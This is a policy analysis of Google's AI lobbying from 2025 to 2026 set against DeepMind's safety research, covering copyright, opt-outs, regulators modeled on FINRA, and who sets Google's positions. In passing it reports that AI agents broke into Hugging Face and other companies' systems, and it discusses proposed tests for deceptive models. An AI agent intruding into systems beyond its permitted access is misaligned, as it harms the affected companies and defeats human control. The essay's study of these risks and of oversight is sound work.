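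In the white paper, Google compares training to "an art student taking inspiration from walking through a gallery". It wants copyright law to focus on outputs, so that a company would be liable if its model reproduced a particular picture, but not for training on it. Copyright owners would report copies and have them removed. Google warns against automatic filters that try to judge whether a new work is "too similar" to an old one.

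Google had made a similar request in Britain. In *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential* (2024), it asked the government to allow text and data mining for commercial purposes. That December, ministers proposed a copyright exception that rights holders could opt out of. Musicians, writers and publishers campaigned against the plan. The data law that Parliament passed in June 2025 required ministers to report on the subject but did not include the exception.

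### Google's opt-out

Google says responsible developers should let website owners choose whether their content is used to train AI. Google's own control, Google-Extended, works through robots.txt, a small file that tells automated programs which pages of a website they may use. If the owner disallows Google-Extended in that file, Google will not use the site's content to train future Gemini models.

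The control is simple for someone who runs a website, but the copyright often belongs to someone else. A novelist can't add an instruction to a site that has posted her book without permission, and a freelance journalist depends on what each newspaper chooses. Opting out also can't remove a work from a model already trained on it. Gondwe argues in Tech Policy Press that the stronger party "collects by default" while the weaker one has to discover the practice and resist it. A large media company has lawyers and engineers to do that, but a local artist may never learn that Google used her work.

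Google-Extended also has not covered all of Google's AI training. According to Bloomberg, Eli Collins, a DeepMind vice president, testified in the search antitrust case against Google in May 2025 that its search division could train AI on material from publishers who had opted out of other AI training. To prevent this, publishers had to block Google's search crawler, which would remove them from Google's search results, and few can do without that traffic.

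Google has deals to pay for specialized content that isn't public, and it is testing payments to websites that help keep its AI answers accurate and up to date. Google decides whom to pay under these arrangements, and in its white paper it doesn't request a legal duty to pay for work that is already public. It also doesn't ask Congress to require AI companies to honor opt-outs, so a less scrupulous competitor could ignore them.

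### What US courts have decided

Congress has not settled the question, so the most important decisions have come from courts. *The Rio Times* summarizes them in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training on books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated copies was not | The judge found training highly transformative |
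| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Fair use in this case | The authors hadn't shown harm to their market |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 2026 | Not fair use | Ross had copied legal summaries to build a competing search tool |

The first two rulings favor Google, but they came from trial judges in California whose decisions don't bind other courts. The third came from a federal appeals court and carries more weight, although the court distinguished Ross's search tool from generative AI. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle the claims over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 each. The settlement concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books, so a company that trains on material from the open web may be in a better position.

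The two California judges disagreed on whether training a model is like teaching a person, which is important to Google's argument. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided the Meta case, rejected that comparison because a child who learns from books can't produce countless competing works in a short time. The same objection applies to Google's comparison with an art student.

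Chhabria thought AI training would often be illegal because the resulting models could flood the market with competing work. Google's focus on outputs can't address this harm. Suppose a model learns from 10,000 romance novels and then writes a million new ones. If none of them copies a passage, nobody has anything to report or remove, but the original novelists could still lose most of their readers.

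If writers lost their living even though every company and reader acted reasonably, that would be a structural risk in DeepMind's sense. But fair use could reduce another structural risk. If developers had to license everything they train on, the richest companies could afford it but small ones could not, which would concentrate AI further. Google would probably do well under either system, since it has the money for licenses and already collects much of the web for its search engine.

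### Is American leadership a safety measure?

Supporters of American leadership in AI argue that it is a form of safety because whoever builds the most capable AI will have the most influence over how the world uses it. They say American developers answer to courts, elected officials and a free press, while China's government could use a lead for surveillance or military power. They also argue that a comfortable lead leaves time to be careful. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can use three of those months for extra tests and still be first.

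This argument deserves to be taken seriously because Shah and colleagues list permanent dictatorship among their structural risks, and a careful leader is better than a careless one. The location of data centers matters too, since companies that can't get electricity in the United States may build in countries where thieves or governments could more easily reach the models. Google linked its requests similarly in its submission, writing that export controls work best alongside more energy and infrastructure at home.

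But a national lead doesn't give any one company time to be careful. Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers that each gain by rushing, could both be American. More electricity lets both train faster but doesn't change the gap between them. Alder could be nine months ahead of every Chinese company and still lose most of its market to Birch if it waited three months. The national lead helps safety only if a rule makes both companies use some of that time for testing.

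More electricity and data may also bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and Shah and colleagues already worry that people will have too little time to notice problems. Safety researchers also need computing power, so not all of the extra capacity would add to the danger, but Google does not reserve any of it for safety in its energy requests. If China builds faster because America does, both countries will end up with more capable models and America's lead may not grow.

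Chip controls fit the safety argument better than electricity does, because they can lengthen a lead by slowing a rival instead of speeding up the leader. Yet Google wanted the government to loosen its chip export rules. Google can partly defend this position, because its complaint concerned cloud companies and it supported action against smugglers. If the US government limits sales to India or Brazil, customers there may turn to Chinese suppliers, which would strengthen China's chip industry.

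"Leadership" has a different meaning in this answer. A country can lead by having the most capable models or by selling its technology to the most customers. Only a lead in capability gives developers time for extra tests. A lead in sales may give the United States more influence over standards abroad, but it also spreads powerful chips to more places, which would make an international inspectorate's job harder. Google supports both kinds of leadership in its submission but doesn't say which should come first when they conflict.

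Google's copyright request has the weakest connection to the idea that American leadership in AI improves safety. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that America could lose the AI race if its developers lacked fair use while Chinese developers used whatever data they liked. Google mainly cited science and innovation. Cheaper training data may help American companies compete, but it gives them no reason to test their models more carefully.

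A government persuaded by the safety argument could offer faster permits only to developers that accept outside testing. President Biden's January 2025 order similarly offered federal land for AI data centers to companies that met security conditions and agreed to government evaluations of their models. President Trump revoked it six months later. Google's requests for faster permits include no such condition.

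## Who sets Google's AI policy positions

Google asked for faster permits without offering outside safety tests in return. It doesn't publish how it makes such decisions, so outsiders have to infer this from the names on its documents, the jobs of its policy staff, and its history with DeepMind.

### Who signs what

Google is the only author of the June 2026 white paper, and no individual's name appears on it. Kent Walker signed the announcement of the paper. Anne Wall's name is on the list of workforce bills that Google supports. Laurie Richardson, the vice president for trust and safety, signed Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026). All three work for Google, not DeepMind.

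DeepMind researchers published the taxonomy paper under their own names. Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, discussed it with reporters and said that AI can and should be regulated, according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Google's policy staff also know about the paper, since Google lists it among the resources on its public policy website, next to *Distributional AGI Safety*. It is therefore unlikely that the white paper leaves out misalignment by oversight.

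Hassabis has signed both kinds of document. In November 2024 he and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president who oversees research and its effects on society, wrote *AI will help us understand the very fabric of reality* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2024). They called for work toward "a regulatory framework that fosters innovation" but didn't say what the framework should require. The July 2026 essay is much more specific. Hassabis signed it alone, wrote it in the first person, and also posted it on X and LinkedIn, as Reece (2026) noted. Perhaps he can say more when no Google executive has to agree with him, but models had also become much more dangerous in the 20 months between the two pieces.

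### DeepMind's own policy staff

DeepMind has its own lawyers and policy staff, so the division between Google writing to governments and DeepMind doing research is less clear than these signatures suggest.

Tom Lue is DeepMind's vice president of Frontier AI Global Affairs and oversees its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*. He previously worked as a lawyer for Google, Waymo and the White House budget office. In May 2024 he signed DeepMind's statement before the Seoul summit (Lue (2024), in *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit*). When DeepMind updated its Frontier Safety Framework in February 2025, he told reporters that a company at the forefront of capabilities also has to be at the forefront of safety (Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025)).

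Owen Larter is DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. DeepMind has also advertised for a *Frontier Policy Lead*, who would "lead our federal and state strategy" in the United States and shape "regulatory frameworks". The Google representative who speaks to a state legislator about a frontier AI bill may therefore be a DeepMind employee.

DeepMind also makes agreements with governments in its own name. In the UK government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, DeepMind promises to exchange technical information with the AI Security Institute, including signs that AI progress is accelerating and evidence of economic effects. Google's 2025 requests to the White House contained nothing similar about acceleration.

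Two internal councils review DeepMind's work. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. As of March 2026, its chairs were Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes no role for either council in deciding what Google asks of governments. Even if a council concluded that deceptive models need stronger safeguards, Google's policy staff could leave deception out of a white paper.

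### How much independence DeepMind has

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly obtained a promise that Google would not use their technology for military purposes. They later asked for much more. One proposal was to give DeepMind the legal structure of a nonprofit, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind, according to a news report quoted in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*.

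Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal story summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), DeepMind's leaders had also suggested a partial spinout, but instead an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. An independent DeepMind could have asked governments for rules that Google disliked, but as part of Google it needs Google's permission to do so.

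Sebastian Mallaby tells the longer story in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby works. That makes the book a good source on what Hassabis wanted from Google, but we should rely on it more cautiously for what Google's lawyers and executives wanted from him.

The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 brought DeepMind still closer to Google. Pichai justified it by saying that a single team with Google's computing power would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Fortune (2023) reported that Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, left management to become chief scientist. But the merger also gave Hassabis more power inside Google. He now ran the team that built Gemini, which made him harder for Google to ignore than when he ran a research lab in London.

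Hassabis and Manyika jointly signed the February 2025 announcement of Google's new AI Principles. Google removed its 2018 list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The new principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, and they allow projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In the announcement, Hassabis and Manyika argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

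The revision matters for DeepMind's review council because the council applies the principles when it reviews projects. If a team had proposed a system for choosing military targets in 2024, the council could have rejected it by citing the list. A year later it would have had to argue that the risks were too great, which is a harder case to win against an enthusiastic customer. Hassabis went along with the change, at least in public. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, recalls him saying in 2022 that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things". Supporting military work isn't necessarily reckless, but it is hard to see the new principles as a victory for the people who had wanted independence.

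DeepMind became even less separate from Google in August 2026. Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message signed by Pichai and Hassabis (2026), that Hassabis would stop running the unit. The company was concentrating its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Hassabis's successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had already moved there. As chairman, Hassabis keeps his reputation and his access to governments, but he no longer controls the team that Google depends on.

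A change three weeks later affected policy more directly. Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team, about 90 people, into its global affairs organization in early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and worse at identifying risks in new models.

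The worry is reasonable, because a team that finds a dangerous ability in a model may now have to report it within the same department that is telling legislators a proposed law is unnecessary. But the move could also help, because nearby experts could explain to policy staff why a draft request missed misalignment. Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public a few weeks after the reorganization, so the change had not stopped it from restricting a model. It should become clearer whether the reorganization changes Google's requests once the company responds to the federal bills introduced in December.

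### Who led in the summer of 2026?

The white paper and Hassabis's essay offer the best chance to see how the two parts of the company work together. Both propose an American body modeled on FINRA, but only Hassabis would eventually make models pass its tests before release, and only he includes deception in those tests. These are the main public events in order:

- **2 June:** Larter discusses frontier governance, and how AI companies form their policies, on a podcast (Frazier and Larter (2026), in *Governing the Frontier with Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*).
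- **17 June:** Hassabis calls for a US-led coalition at the G7 lunch in France.
- **25 June:** Google publishes the white paper, and Walker announces it.
- **14 July:** Hassabis publishes his essay.
- **28 July:** The same podcast releases an interview with Walker.

Hassabis may well have started work on his plan before Google started its white paper, although Google published first. Axios reported that he spent "months" quietly building support for the plan before releasing it, and he described the Trump administration's reaction as "very positive". If "months" means at least two, he was briefing people by mid-May, about six weeks before the white paper came out. The timing doesn't prove that Walker's department followed his lead, because a 21-page policy paper also takes time to write and Google may have begun it in the spring.

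Walker and Hassabis both draw on the FINRA model, but they could each have picked up the idea from somewhere else. Google writes that the concept "isn't a new one", and its passage on FARO links to a Lawfare article arguing that AI companies should regulate each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also helping to develop a similar plan that summer.

Kevin Frazier interviewed Walker in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI* (Frazier and Walker, 2026), after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Frazier kept returning to loss of control. He asked whether Google was "not dreaming big enough" and whether Washington needed a kill switch. Walker answered that FARO would complement testing by classified agencies and the national laboratories, and the risks he listed were CBRN and cyberattacks. Neither man mentions Hassabis or his essay,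 published two weeks earlier, which offered an answer to Frazier's question by proposing tests for deception and a coordinated slowdown if things got bad enough.

The two executives also reason differently. Walker wants "light-touch regulation" so that America doesn't fall behind in a global race. Hassabis writes that because of the race, capabilities are outpacing our understanding of the technology, and that solving the technical risks will take "time and space" that the field isn't giving itself. Walker thinks regulators should look at outputs and avoid micromanaging the science, but Hassabis's check for readable reasoning would restrict how a developer may build a model. If a developer found a way for models to reason faster without words, it could use that method under Walker's principle but might have trouble passing Hassabis's tests.

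The proposals still have enough in common, including industry funding and capability thresholds, that someone who heard only a short summary of each could easily mistake them for the same plan.

### Three readings

One reading is that Walker's department, Global Affairs, chooses what Google asks governments for, while DeepMind's leaders can say what they like in their own names. The signatures and Walker's silence about the essay are consistent with this. It would also explain why Google asked for the parts of the FINRA model that burden it least. But Hassabis briefed the White House himself, and DeepMind hired people to run its own federal and state strategy. A department with complete control over policy would probably not have allowed both.

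**DeepMind supplies the frontier half.** Google says in the white paper that it drew on DeepMind's governance work, and its proposal that every developer publish a safety framework closely follows DeepMind's practice. Walker's staff could then have written the chapters on jobs, copyright and energy. This reading doesn't easily explain why FARO's capability standard leaves out some risks that DeepMind's framework covers. Walker's staff could have narrowed the list, but so could Lue and Larter, who also work on policy and may have thought that a proposal limited to weapons and cyberattacks had a better chance in Washington.

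**The leaders coordinate and divide the audience.** Google could present a modest plan that legislators might adopt quickly, while Hassabis used his scientific reputation to prepare them for a stronger one. If the stronger plan went badly, Google could call it his personal opinion. The timing and the shared model fit this reading, and Hassabis had worked with a Google executive on public statements before. The interview counts against it, because Walker didn't point to the essay when Frazier asked for something more ambitious. He could easily have done so if the two men had agreed to support each other.

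A combination of the first two seems most likely. DeepMind probably supplied much of the material on frontier models, and Global Affairs probably had the final say over what became a company request. Hassabis would then have been important enough to ask for more in public, but not to make Google ask for it. This is an inference from a few documents, and a single internal email could disprove it if leaked.

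Outsiders don't know who drafted the section on FARO, whether Hassabis approved it, whether Walker read the essay before it appeared, or what Pichai thought. Pichai signed neither document, but he had authority over both men and could have settled any disagreement between them about compulsory tests.

The private briefings are the largest gap in what is known. Hassabis may have described his own plan to officials, or FARO, or an earlier version of both. An official might reasonably have assumed that he was speaking for Google. Federal lobbying records are unlikely to help, because few chief executives spend enough time lobbying to count as lobbyists under the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

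## Explanations for the gap between research and lobbying

Knowing who wrote Google's requests would not by itself explain why they leave so much out. In March 2025 Google complained that policymakers paid too much attention to risk, and in June 2026 it proposed a regulator. Both times it asked for help with misuse, left out misalignment, and said little about structural risk apart from jobs. The table lists six explanations and the evidence we would expect if each were the main one.

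| Explanation | Risks that reach the requests | When the requests change | Whether the remedies bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | Those Google can address cheaply | When uncertainty starts to cost sales | Only where Google already complies or rivals would pay more |
| Division of labor | Those engineers can't handle alone | When researchers reach the limits of what they can do | Yes, for the part left to government |
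| Adaptation to the government | Those officials already worry about | When officials change, or change their minds | As far as officials want |
| Fear of slow adoption | Those that put people off AI | When public trust falls | Yes, if the rule builds trust without delaying products much |
| The race | Those that competition makes worse | When rivals are ready to move too | Yes, on every competitor |
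| Unlike documents | All four, once the documents are of the same kind | When Google writes a different kind of document | No clear prediction |

### Commercial interest

Google may be asking governments for policies that will make it money. Brakel thinks AI companies "have little other choice, given they act in the interest of their shareholders". This could be true even if nobody at Google were cynical about safety, because a government affairs department that asked for expensive rules would be doing its job badly.

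This explanation fits most of the March 2025 submission, including the requests on electricity, copyright, chip exports and liability. It also fits FARO. Google notes in the white paper that most frontier labs already have safety frameworks, so a duty to publish one would require almost no change from Google. The freeze on Anthropic's models that month had also made predictable rules more valuable.

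Commercial interest is a harder explanation for the omission of misalignment. A legal duty to cover loss of control would burden careless competitors more than Google, whose Framework already covers it. Google would therefore have had reason to ask for that duty if it wanted to burden its rivals, but not if it wanted light rules for everyone. Commercial interest explains the omission only if Google cares more about limiting its own burden than about gaining from its rivals' burden.

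Research on corporate influence gives some support to this version. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews, held in early 2024, with congressional staff, academics, think tank researchers and other policy experts. The researchers contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define *regulatory capture* as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Companies using rules to hold back competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert said that barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

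The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes ask for regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that they support rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which spares them new costs and makes competitors catch up. FARO's rule on safety frameworks fits this last explanation fairly well, although Google proposed it more than two years after the interviews.

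Wei and colleagues also asked how companies exert influence. The most common answers were:

- agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider (15 of 17 interviews)
- advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying through trade associations (13)
- influence over academic research (10)
- information management, usually withholding facts that only the company has (9)

Agenda-setting is the most relevant to Google. The experts' examples included warnings about an AI race with China and a preference for regulating particular uses of AI over general-purpose models, and Google has made both arguments. But these interviews record what outsiders believe about companies, and most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. No government has adopted FARO, so it can't yet be a case of capture.

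Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, are less cautious and call regulatory capture an emergency. They listed 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The three narratives that companies and governments used most often to justify capture were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. Google used two of these in 2025 when it complained that misguided regulation hurts innovation and national competitiveness.

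We can infer little about Google's motives from this, because someone who sincerely believed that regulation slowed innovation would use the same words. Assigning the labels also takes a lot of judgment. Before discussing their disagreements, the two readers of each article had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

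A third group, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), tested the idea that companies gain control by overwhelming officials with technical material. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They found that businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, and concluded that comments alone are probably not a means of regulatory capture.

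Google's 2025 submission seems to have given the White House too little information, since it included none of DeepMind's findings on deceptive models. But "withholding" would be the wrong word, because DeepMind published the taxonomy paper soon afterwards and any official can read it.

Kevin Frazier raised the commercial explanation in his interview with Kent Walker, asking whether FARO was big tech's attempt at a "regulatory moat". Walker agreed that a new body should learn from older ones about boards and incentives, then returned to the need for expert standards. He didn't say what would stop FARO from favoring its largest members. FINRA, the model he chose, has had this problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that a consulting firm found at least 13 brokerages that deserved FINRA's "restricted" label for high-risk firms, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year it could.

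### Adaptation to the government in power

A sensible company asks for what the current government might grant, since a request that officials will certainly reject achieves nothing. In March 2025, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025), the US government was moving from a "risk-averse approach" to "full-throttle acceleration". Right after complaining about disproportionate attention to risk, Google acknowledged that this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration".

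The timing is the strongest evidence for this explanation. In 2023, under President Biden, Google asked governments to fund alignment research and impose legal duties on high-risk systems. It dropped both requests under President Trump. It proposed FARO a few weeks after Trump signed an order on frontier models, and copied the order's provision on early access. Kahn calls Hassabis's similar plan "politically astute" because the administration had rejected licensing but might accept a body the labs funded and joined voluntarily.

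But Fortune (2025) compared four of the 2025 submissions, all written to the same government, and found that the companies "don't all want the same things". Anthropic, for example, was open to a legal duty to test models. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* judged Google's submission "weaker". The government's mood can explain why Google led with growth, but Google still had some choice about how much to say on risk.

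In one case, Google also asked for less than the government had already offered. The White House's July 2025 plan included research that would help with misalignment. Google could have endorsed that research in its 2026 white paper without political risk, but it did not.

### Handling technical risks inside the company

DeepMind's engineers can train a model, monitor it and read its logs, while a government can supply classified knowledge about weapons or permits for power lines. It would make sense for Google to deal with misalignment itself and ask officials only for what they alone can provide. Google's request for government tests in areas where officials have "unique expertise" fits this explanation very well. Google's long discussions of loss of control in its safety reports fit it too, because a company that was ignoring the danger would be unlikely to publish so much about it.

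Structural risk doesn't fit the explanation that Google divides the work between research and lobbying. Shah and colleagues set this risk aside because engineers can't supply the norms and institutions needed to address it. If lobbying covered what engineers can't, race pressure and concentrated power should be near the top of Google's requests, but they are almost absent. Google also can't handle all of misalignment alone, since its engineers can't control what a competitor's model does.

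A less flattering explanation is that the researchers and lobbyists don't talk much. Brakel told an audience of AI researchers that technical staff at the companies "might not be fully aware" of what their government relations teams do. That is plausible for many engineers, but a lack of contact is a less plausible explanation for the white paper, which draws on DeepMind's governance work and links to its Framework.

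### The danger of missing out

Google gives its own answer in the white paper's summary, writing that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out on AI's life-changing benefits". This is a serious position, though critics may find it convenient. Suppose AI could help find a drug that saved 10,000 lives a year. If a safety rule delayed the drug by a year, 10,000 people would die whom the drug would have saved, and nobody could identify them. The delay would still be worth it if the rule also cut the chance of a disaster that would kill 20 million people by one in a thousand, since that would save 20,000 lives on average. It would not be worth it if the cut were only one in ten thousand, which would save 2,000.

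People who disagree about such numbers can reach opposite conclusions in good faith. Google gives no numbers, so readers can't check how it decided that missing out was the greater risk.

Walker seems to believe that fear slows adoption. He told Frazier that "optimism is a strategic advantage" and that, in a recent survey of more than 60 countries, Americans were the least optimistic about AI. If he is right, some regulation is useful because it reassures people. This would explain why the most definite duties in the white paper concern chatbots for children and fake images, which ordinary people see and worry about. It would also explain how Google could go from complaining about the focus on risk to asking for a regulator without changing its mind about the danger.

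The argument is weaker for tests of new frontier models. A hospital can adopt last year's model while the developer spends three months testing the next one, so delaying new models need not delay adoption. By late July 2026, rogue AI agents were also frightening the public, so a company trying to restore trust had a good reason to talk about loss of control. But when Frazier raised it, Walker listed CBRN and cyber risks.

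*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which appeared 14 months before Google's proposal, defends a privately run regulator on different grounds. It warns that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies might capture a central government regulator, as AI companies might. AI threatens these groups' incomes, so they could press the regulator to protect them from competition. The worry is reasonable for AI products that replace professionals, but a lawyers' association has no obvious reason to interfere with a test for bioweapons risk.

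David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, also thought Hassabis's version had merit and preferred it to direct government regulation, according to Kahn. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory.

### Acting alone in a race

Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, each lose by being careful alone. Google could be in the same position, privately worried about misalignment but unable to slow down while OpenAI and Anthropic carry on. If so, its requests to governments should change when its rivals' requests do, and they did. OpenAI published its blueprint in early June 2026, Google followed within weeks, and by mid-July Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had each published a plan, according to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026).

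The race is a much worse explanation of what Google asked for. A company that acts alone puts itself at a disadvantage in the race, but asking for a law that binds everyone disadvantages it far less. A worried company in a race should therefore want compulsory rules with real penalties, as Alder would. Google instead left most of FARO's obligations vague.

Two later events support the same conclusion. In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators access inside Anthropic, a commitment Altman said he would match. Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but announced nothing similar, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Subscribers then sued Google and three other companies, claiming that a coordinated slowdown broke antitrust law. The lawsuit gives Google good reason to avoid private promises and ask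 Congress for a rule.

The other event is a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google and Anthropic took opposite sides on it. Google may only have disliked the four-month schedule, or preferred a federal law. Still, a company held back only by its competitors should welcome a bill like this, because it would apply to them too.

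### Comparing unlike documents

One explanation is that the apparent gap only reflects the difference between a research paper on severe risks and a reply to a White House questionnaire. Google does discuss misalignment where it is relevant, as in its safety reports and its report on the OECD's website.

The type of document explains the difference in tone between Google's 2025 submission and DeepMind's paper, but it can't explain differences between documents of the same kind. Google and Anthropic answered the same White House request, and only Anthropic proposed that testing could become mandatory. Google's white paper and Hassabis's essay are both proposals for an American regulator from the same summer, but only the essay covers deception.

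*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found "a variety of proposals without clear rules". Google's vagueness about what would be compulsory is therefore fairly normal for the industry and doesn't need an explanation specific to Google.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The change was smaller than it looks. Google no longer complained about attention to risk and it proposed a different remedy, but it still ranked missing out above every other danger.

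Google says it proposed a regulator because recent advances in cybersecurity and biology "have highlighted the need for appropriate safeguards". The company was at least partly responding to more dangerous models, which would explain why it concentrated on those two fields. If Google follows the evidence, its next proposal should cover loss of control, because AI agents have since broken into several companies' systems.

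The timing of Google's proposal doesn't show why the company made it. Within about a month, officials froze a competitor's models, the president signed an order, OpenAI published a blueprint and two members of Congress released a draft bill. Google would be expected to propose something that June whether the explanation is commercial interest, adaptation, the race or new evidence of danger.

Commercial interest and sincere belief are even harder to separate, because Google sells the technology that it thinks people should adopt faster. An executive can believe the white paper and also earn more if Congress follows it. Gregory Gondwe, who criticizes Google's plan in Tech Policy Press, argues that lawmakers should not dismiss it just because it comes from Google. That is good advice for judging the proposal, since a regulator can be well or badly designed regardless of why Google proposed it.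 Google's motives matter more for predicting how it will respond when someone proposes a stricter regulator.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

If an early draft of the white paper covered misalignment, comments on the deleted passage could help explain why it was cut. A lawyer's note about liability would support the commercial interest explanation, and a note about the White House's likely reaction would support adaptation. A researcher's note that Google could manage the problem better than any regulator would support the division of labor explanation.

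**Google's amendments to the SAFE AI Act.** The draft act would let the government require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, according to Hashim and colleagues. Both provisions would bind Google on misalignment. Google's amendments would be better evidence of its motives than simple opposition, which it could explain by pointing out that the draft leaves stronger state laws in place. If Google accepted the oversight rules but tried to remove the liability, cost would be the likely motive. If it accepted both on condition that they covered every competitor, the race with competitors would look like a much better explanation than it does now.

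Google's requests in early 2027 could help test whether the company adapts its lobbying to the politicians in power. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate AI companies. If Google starts asking for rules on loss of control as soon as the committees change hands, that would suggest adaptation. A major new incident at the same time would make the cause unclear, because it could also explain the change.

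Some rules would speed up AI adoption but help Google's competitors. For example, Congress might require AI companies to let customers move their data and agents easily to a rival's system. More people would probably try AI if they knew they could leave, but Google could lose some of them. If Google supported such a rule, it would be much easier to believe that Google's main worry is missing out on AI's benefits.
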